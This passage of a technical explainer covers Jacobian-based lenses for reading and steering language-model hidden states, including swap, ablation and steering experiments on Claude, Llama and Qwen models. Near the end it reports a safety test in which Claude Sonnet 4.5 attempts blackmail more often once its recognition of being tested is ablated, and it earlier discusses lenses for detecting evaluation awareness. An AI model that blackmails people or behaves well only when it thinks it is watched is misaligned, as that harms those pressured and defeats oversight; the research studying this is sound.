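The program can therefore multiply each target by its factor before summing the targets, run the backward pass, and then multiply each source's result by that source's factor. Handling the real and imaginary parts separately doubles the number of passes. An energy filter can't be applied this way, because whether it keeps a pair depends on the source and target together.

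The choice of texts matters at every frequency. Poetry with a regular metre and code with regular indentation might well produce different periodic effects in the same model.

### All the weight on one prompt

Putting all the weight on a single prompt is the most extreme form of selection. Nothing cancels between contexts, so the result describes that prompt in detail.

For a single prompt, Golden computes one matrix per input token. Together, these matrices rebuild the model's final state with an error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision. This works because the backward pass treats the normalisation divisors, activation gates and attention weights as constants. Llama 3.1 8B continues the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "Golden". The leading directions of the matrices correspond to general words for bridges in earlier layers, and to places around San Francisco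 in later ones.

Near-perfect reconstruction alone doesn't show that a matrix describes how the network works. For a single input vector x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² also turns x into y exactly, yet it contains no information about the network in between. The case for Golden's matrices therefore depends on how the program builds them from the model's own weights and gates. Because they are not ordinary derivatives, they need not predict how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Golden notes that the matrices would be extremely different even a short distance from the original input.

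A steering experiment shows that such a matrix contains content from its own prompt. Golden took the matrices for "The Golden Gate", which the model completes with "Bridge", applied them to the input of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about a trip to Arizona with a trail in the Grand Canyon named after the bridge. This content makes the matrix useful for steering towards a chosen topic, but averaging over unrelated texts is meant to remove it.

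Single-prompt Jacobians can also show which input words a prediction depends on. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, take the Jacobian J_t from the input vector of token t to the final state at the last position, choose an output direction v, and define the token's influence as

‖vᵀJ_t‖

The influence of token t is the largest change along the direction v that a small nudge of fixed size to that token can cause. One backward pass gives the influence of every token in the prompt. If v is the unembedding row of a word, the influence measures the effect on that word's score. Another choice for v is the direction in which a small change most alters the whole probability distribution. This suits translation, where several continuations may be equally good. A third choice is the direction of the final state itself, whose length controls how confident the prediction is.

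In one example, Llama 3.2 1B's prediction that a person is "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", while its prediction of "conservative" depended most on "the South". Liu and colleagues also tested their scores by removing tokens from prompts, using six models and two datasets. The scores for the whole distribution and for confidence significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

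Like Jacobian energy, influence is a length and has no sign. The score for "Columbia" measures how sensitive the prediction is to the word, but not whether a particular change to it would make "liberal" more or less likely. One sentence also doesn't show that the model links Columbia with liberals in general. In a sentence about Colombian exports that misspells the country's name, the same token might have no influence on "liberal". Establishing a general link requires someone to choose many sentences to test.

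### The examples behind the weights

Choosing a filter or learning weights requires a standard for good readouts, which comes from examples. The resulting lens therefore depends on both the corpus that supplies the derivatives and the examples that determine which derivatives to keep.

The energy filters of Yan and colleagues illustrate this dependence. The strongest 20% is the best choice across all their prompts, while the strongest 10% is best for spelling mistakes alone, with a score of 19.25. For multi-step questions alone, the ordinary lens is a better choice than any energy filter. The model and the 200 fitting texts are the same in all three cases.

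Choosing and scoring a filter on the same prompts also inflates its measured score. If four filters are equally good, the highest measured score will on average exceed the true score by about one standard error. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain on Qwen3-8B, because the 10% and 20% filters score almost the same. But those two filters share half or more of their pairs, so their scores are not independent.

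The J++ lens is more prone to this problem because it learns many weights instead of one cut-off. With 50 clusters in each of 36 layers, for example, it would learn 1,800 weights. These weights can only mix the clusters' averaged Jacobians, which provides some protection. A freely trained matrix for a model with 4,096 entries per state has almost 17 million numbers, and could pick up correlations that don't reflect any derivative in the model. Still, if the target in every example is a hidden English noun, training will favour clusters whose readouts are English nouns.

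Selection can affect a lens even when no weights are learned. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the R-lens's developers kept the version that gave the best readouts, and according to the collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, they did the same for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both chosen versions multiply the gradient through the shared expert, a part of the network active for every token, by four. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the collection offers an R-lens with only the basic rules. Comparing R-lenses across these models therefore also means comparing different amounts of tuning.

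Tuning is most risky when the examples resemble the question the lens will later be used to answer. A team might adjust the context weights until the lens lists "test" and "evaluation" on prompts that are obviously tests, then use it to check whether a model recognises subtler ones. The adjusted lens might keep the contexts in which the model prepares to write about tests and drop those in which "test" refers to cricket or blood samples. The lens could then list "test" more often because of this selection, with no change in what the model recognises. Running the lens on ordinary prompts from the same domain, such as real homework questions, would show how often it lists those words when nobody is testing the model.

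## When an averaged direction predicts the effect of an intervention

Even if a researcher tunes a lens until its word lists look right, its vectors may not change the model's output as expected. Adding a J-lens vector to a hidden state should raise the score of the vector's word, and this prediction can be tested. Because the prediction is based on an average of slopes, it can fail if the step is too large for a slope to describe its effect, if the slope for the current prompt has the opposite sign from the average, or if the reference corpus contained no prompts of that kind.

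### How long a step the slope covers

Let f be the score of one output token as a function of the hidden state h. Adding α times a vector v gives

f(h + αv) = f(h) + α(g·v) + (α²/2) vᵀHv + higher terms

Here g is the gradient of the score at h, so g·v is the slope along v. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how that slope changes as h moves along v. The averaged Jacobian estimates only the slope term.

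Suppose the slope g·v is 2, the curvature vᵀHv is −0.5 and the higher terms are zero. A step of α = 1 raises the score by 1.75, close to the predicted 2. A step of 4 raises it by 4, half the predicted 8. A step of 8 leaves the score unchanged, and a larger step lowers it. In general, if the curvature along the path never exceeds K in absolute value, the change has the predicted sign for any positive α below 2|g·v|/K.

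The derivative reliably predicts the effect of tiny steps. *JLence*, a from-scratch reproduction of the J-lens for small Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, compared its Jacobian's predictions with the measured effects of small nudges and found that they agreed to within about 1–2%. But experimenters rarely take steps that small. In their steering tests, Murphy and Brostow add a vector whose length equals the median length of the layer's hidden states, at every position after the opening ones. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length to a hidden state turns it by 45 degrees, and the derivative may not predict the effect of a change that large.

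Much shorter steps can change an answer. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, searched for the shortest step that would do so. They took the word that most often topped the J-lens list across the last ten layers just before the model answered a question. They then added or subtracted that word's vector at all ten layers, increasing the step in increments of 1% of the hidden state's length until the meaning of the answer changed. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, changing Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers required an average step of 15%, compared with 5% for its wrong answers. Across five datasets and three models, the averages ranged from about 2% to 18% and were always lower for wrong answers.

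These percentages understate the total push. Steps of 5% at each of ten layers can add up to roughly half the state's length if neighbouring layers' vectors point in similar directions and the model doesn't undo the change.

The required step also depends on how close the competing answers are. To first order, answer b overtakes answer a when α(g_b − g_a)·v exceeds a's lead. With a slope difference of 10, a lead of 2 requires a step of 0.2, while a lead of 0.5 requires only 0.05. A short step may therefore reflect a narrow lead rather than an unusually steep slope. Komanduri and colleagues also found that answers which change easily tend to have more spread-out token probabilities, which would fit this explanation. A step that changes the answer on one prompt may not change it on another, even if the vector and its slope are the same.

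### How often the slope has the expected sign

Let X be the slope g·v in a randomly chosen context, with mean m above 0 and standard deviation s across contexts. Then the share of contexts that respond in the expected direction is at least

P(X > 0) ≥ m²/(m² + s²)

To see why, take any c ≥ 0. Every context with X ≤ 0 has (m − X + c)² ≥ (m + c)². The mean of (m − X + c)² over all contexts is s² + c², so at most a fraction (s² + c²)/(m + c)² of contexts can have X ≤ 0. This bound is lowest when c = s²/m, where it equals s²/(m² + s²).

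| Mean m | Standard deviation s | Guaranteed share with the expected sign | Share if slopes are normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 69% |

This guarantee is much weaker than the one for normally distributed slopes, but no stronger guarantee holds for every distribution. If a fifth of contexts have a slope of 5 and the rest have a slope of 0, then m = 1, s = 2, and exactly 20% of contexts respond.

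The mean effect of a J-lens vector on its own word's score must be positive over the reference corpus. The vector is the average gradient of that score (with the divisor in the final normalisation held fixed), and the inner product of a non-zero vector with itself is positive. Murphy and Brostow show that no other vector of the same length has a larger mean effect. Their result applies when the vector is added at every position at once and the word's score is summed over all positions, as it is in the J-lens. Changing one position and looking only at the next token measures a small part of that total.

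The direction with the largest mean effect can be unreliable across contexts. Suppose the gradients in two equally common contexts are (1, 4) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 1), and a step of length 1 in that direction raises the score by about 3.5 in the first context and lowers it by about 0.7 in the second. A step of length 1 along (1, 0) raises it by 1 in both. The averaged direction has the larger mean effect, about 1.4 compared with 1, but it lowers the score half the time. An experimenter who needs an intervention to work on every prompt would do better with (1, 0), but can't identify that direction from the average alone.

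The context coherence that Ostrow and colleagues define is related to sign agreement, but it weights each context by the size of its effect. For a single score, a coherence of ρ means that contexts with the wrong sign account for (1 − ρ)/2 of the total effect size. In the snow example with equal numbers of Norwegian and Australian texts, the coherence is one third, so wrong-sign effects make up a third of the total even though they occur in half of the contexts.

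### Carrying a direction to new text

Suppose that a direction fails in a certain share of the reference contexts, and that no context is more than B times as frequent in some new text as in the corpus. Write P(c) and Q(c) for the frequencies of context c in the corpus and in the new text. Adding up the contexts where the direction fails gives

Q(failure) = Σ Q(c) ≤ B Σ P(c) = B × P(failure)

so the share of failures grows at most B-fold.

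For example, suppose code makes up 5% of the contexts in the corpus and 50% in the new text, while the mixture within code and within non-code stays the same. Code becomes 10 times as common and everything else becomes rarer, so B is 10. A failure rate of 2% can then rise to at most 20%, which happens if all the failures were in code. The bound soon becomes useless when the starting rate is high. If we know only that m = 1 and s = 0.5, up to 20% of the reference contexts may fail, and with B = 5 the limit for new text is 100%.

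If a context occurs in the new text but never in the corpus, no finite B exists. Suppose a token's score is a(1 − 2z), where a is the feature to be steered and z is 1 after the marker that opens a chat turn and 0 elsewhere. In encyclopedia articles z is always 0, so the slope with respect to a is 1 in every context and every refit gives the same result. After the marker in a chat, the slope is −1, so the average from the articles predicts the wrong sign. Adding more articles to the corpus would not correct this error.

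This objection, taken literally, would rule out nearly every new prompt, because long texts rarely repeat word for word. In practice, one has to choose which kinds of context matter, apply the bound to those kinds, and assume that a direction fails equally often within each kind in both bodies of text. Language and subject are obvious criteria, but the number of preceding tokens may matter too, since the default recipe stops at 128. Long steps raise a similar problem even on prompts from the corpus, because the altered hidden state may be unlike any state that ordinary text produces.

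### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues test J-lens vectors mainly by swapping. Given the vectors v_s and v_t for a source and a target word, they find the coefficients c_s and c_t that best describe the part of the hidden state lying in the plane of the two vectors. They then exchange the coefficients and leave the rest of the state alone. The change to the state is

(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

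The swap's step size is the difference between the hidden state's source and target coefficients, c_s and c_t. With c_s = 4 and c_t = 1, the swap subtracts 3 units of the source vector and adds 3 units of the target vector. If the two coefficients are nearly equal, the swap barely changes the hidden state.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They used the J-lens to swap the chosen item for one that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made the model name rugby. Across fourteen categories, these swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

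To compare the J-space with the rest of the hidden state, they also built a concept vector without the lens. They took the hidden state just before the model answers "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part.

| Vectors used in the swap | Target reaches the top five |
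|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The remainder holds about 93% of the concept vector's variance, so high variance doesn't make a direction effective. However, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the experiment compares the two parts at equal length, not at the lengths they have inside the model. The J-space part holds 6–7% of the variance, so before rescaling it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

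The task also favours the J-lens, whose vectors are by definition the directions that make the model output particular words. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a harder test. In the spider prompt, the average predicts that the vector for "ant" will raise the score of "ant". It does not predict that the answer will change to 6, an effect that averaging is meant to cancel. The experimenter predicts the 6 by assuming that the later layers will process the new vector as they would the concept of an ant.

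An averaged direction often predicts the effect of an intervention. On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the matching new answer the top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This result would be less interesting if the vector for the intermediate concept already contained some of the direction for the answer, as the vector for "ant" might for "6", the number of legs an ant has. But swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of its depth. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only by adding the answer's direction, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

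Gurnee and colleagues also applied the same swap to different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen such question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the size of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers.

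Failures were concentrated where the source word's vector was only weakly present in the original state. One reason is that, under the swap formula, a small source coefficient usually produces a small step. The improvement from doubling the step supports this explanation for some trials. For numbers, the model may instead use directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match, in which case a longer step would mostly add disturbance.

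### The same vector in different contexts

A well-chosen vector may affect the output only at certain points in a reply. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The word "lightning" appeared where Claude's reply named the thought, but not earlier. Across 100 concepts, Claude's replies named the injected concept in most trials at suitable strengths.

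Suppose the vector has a slope of 5 at one output position in 50 and a slope of 0 at the others. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the sign bound guarantees a response at only 2% of positions, which is exactly the share that responds. The vector is very effective where the prompt calls for a report, but averaging over positions would make it look weak.

The effect of an intervention depends on the task as well as the position. In an experiment with eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for the passage's language with that of another language across the tokens of the question. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent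 Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

"Spanish" appeared in the lens's word lists about equally often in all these tasks. A word can therefore rank high in a readout even if the model's next output does not depend on that direction. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing bypasses the J-space. The continuation may instead get its language from the hidden states of the passage, which the swap did not change. Repeating the swap on the passage tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

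A similar experiment on line lengths gives weaker evidence. The model either continued a text with fixed-width lines or stated how many characters a line contained. Swapping number words in the forties for those in the sixties changed the stated count from 46 to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. But number words were absent from the readouts during the continuation task, and swapping two coefficients that are both close to zero changes very little. The method itself therefore partly explains why the line breaks didn't move.

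In one case, removing a concept's direction had the reverse effect, making the model more likely to name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a country without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name either the country or a country that the sentence does *not* describe. Removing the "France" direction between 38% and 54% of the way through the network barely affected performance on the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. Removing a different country's direction, with a change of the same size, had a much smaller effect.

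At those layers, avoiding the word "France" apparently depends on the "France" direction, so in this context the direction lowers the word's score, although it raises it on average. Between 75% and 92% of the way through the model, removing the direction made "France" less likely in both tasks. An experimenter who knows only the word attached to a vector could therefore predict the wrong sign for an intervention's effect, depending on the question and the layer.

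### Removing a direction

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens in their causal-effect test. They ablated each lens's direction for a concept by setting the hidden state's component along it to zero, then measured the change in the output probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept caused roughly twice the divergence of ablating the direction from either other lens.

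The divergence has no sign, so it would also be large if the ablation had simply damaged the computation. Swaps are more informative because the experimenter specifies the expected answer in advance. J-lens swaps produced that answer substantially more often than logit-lens or tuned-lens swaps on all three sizes of Claude.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. Doing this over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a text. It also fell much less on mathematics problems when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. J-lens directions therefore matter a great deal for some tasks, but removing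 one won't necessarily affect every task in which its word appears.

Errors in the vector also affect ablation more than reading. Suppose the model represents a concept with strength 1 along a direction u, and the J-lens vector has a cosine of 0.7 with u. Removing the component along the J-lens vector leaves 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of the concept. Cancelling the concept completely requires subtracting 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 units of the vector, which also moves the state about 1.02 units in an unrelated direction, slightly more than the concept's original strength. In a readout with the same vector, the word might still rank first.

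Interventions are harder to interpret when the model writes a long response. In a safety test that gives Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 responses.

They take this as evidence that an internal recognition of the test helps to prevent blackmail. A simpler explanation is that the ablation stops the model from writing words like "fictional" in its reasoning. Because the model reads its own reasoning, the absence of those words could alone change its later decision. Blocking the same 28 tokens in the output, without changing the hidden states, would test this. If blackmail rose just as much, the ablation would be little evidence for a separate internal recognition.

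### Tests on open models

Murphy and Brostow tested J-lens vectors on open models and derived a more demanding prediction. If the experimenter adds the J-lens vector of word s, rescaled to length 1, the score of any other word t should change in proportion to

d(t) · d(s)/‖d(s)‖

A push towards "dog" should therefore raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", by an amount that the two words' vectors determine. This predicts the side effects on thousands of words, so it is much less likely to hold by chance than a prediction about one word.

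They used these side effects to compare models. They fitted a rotation that maps one language model's J-lens vectors onto another's, then steered the second model with rotated vectors for 300 words not used in the fit. They correlated the rotated vectors' side effects on 2,499 other words with the side effects of the second model's own vectors. The rank correlation was 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 in late layers, where 1 would mean the same order. Rotations fitted on shuffled word pairs gave no positive correlation. This supports the idea that similar J-lens vectors have similar effects. It doesn't measure how accurately the formula predicts the effects in a single model, because both sets of side effects were measured, not predicted.

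Murphy and Brostow also rotated vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. In a picture with a dog in each half, they added the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" to the image patches in one half. Across many such pairs of objects, the model named the new object only in the edited half in 92% of tests. With Qwen3-VL's own J-lens vectors, it did so in 100% of tests.

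The effect again depended on the context. Rotated vectors made the model name the new object 87% of the time on full photos of the object to be replaced, 38% on photos of unrelated things, and 26% on plain grey images. The difference vector evidently works best when the image shows the object to be replaced, such as a dog when the new object is an elephant.

These results are some evidence that the vectors can work on new kinds of input, since the language models' Jacobians came from 256 Wikipedia passages and the vectors influenced answers about photographs. But the test words named common objects, and Murphy and Brostow chose the step size beforehand on other pairs of objects. The vector for an abstract word such as "evaluation", whose use differs more between kinds of text, might transfer much worse.

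The effect of the reference corpus on interventions is still largely a matter of theory, because none of these groups published a comparison of the same intervention with vectors from different kinds of text. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricted corpora but did not report intervention results separately for each kind of text. Komanduri and colleagues used ready-made lenses, and Murphy and Brostow fitted their language models' lenses only on Wikipedia. *Sparse Readout Prism* compares the readouts of its English and Chinese fits, but not their effects in interventions.

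*DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* provides averaged Jacobians for Qwen3-4B, fitted on mathematics prompts with Anthropic's estimator. If someone fitted a second set for the same model on Wikipedia, they could run identical swaps with both sets and compare the answers, first on mathematics problems and then on ordinary prose.

### Checking a direction before using it

Until such comparisons exist, anyone who wants to rely on a J-lens vector can check it in four steps.

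1. Fit the lens twice on separate samples of the original kind of text, and take the cosine between the two vectors for the word of interest at the layer where the intervention will happen. A low cosine means that sampling error alone could spoil an ablation. More text should then help.

2. Fit it again on the kind of text where the intervention will take place, with similar lengths and formatting. Compare this vector with the first two. If it differs from them much more than they differ from each other, the corpus matters for this word, and the vector from the target text is the better candidate.

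3. Compute the slope g·v on separate prompts of the target kind, at the positions the intervention will change. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient g for a chosen output score. Count how often the sign is right, and look at the exceptions for a common cause, such as a question that asks the model to avoid the word. If 100 independent prompts show no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. If the final use will contain some contexts up to ten times as often as these prompts do, that limit rises to 30%.

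4. Intervene on prompts that played no part in fitting the lens or choosing the layer and step size. Write down the expected answer first, and try each step at half its length as well. If the full step changes the score by much less than twice as much, curvature is already important. Repeat the test with random directions and with other words' J-lens vectors of the same length, because a large enough push in almost any direction can change an answer.
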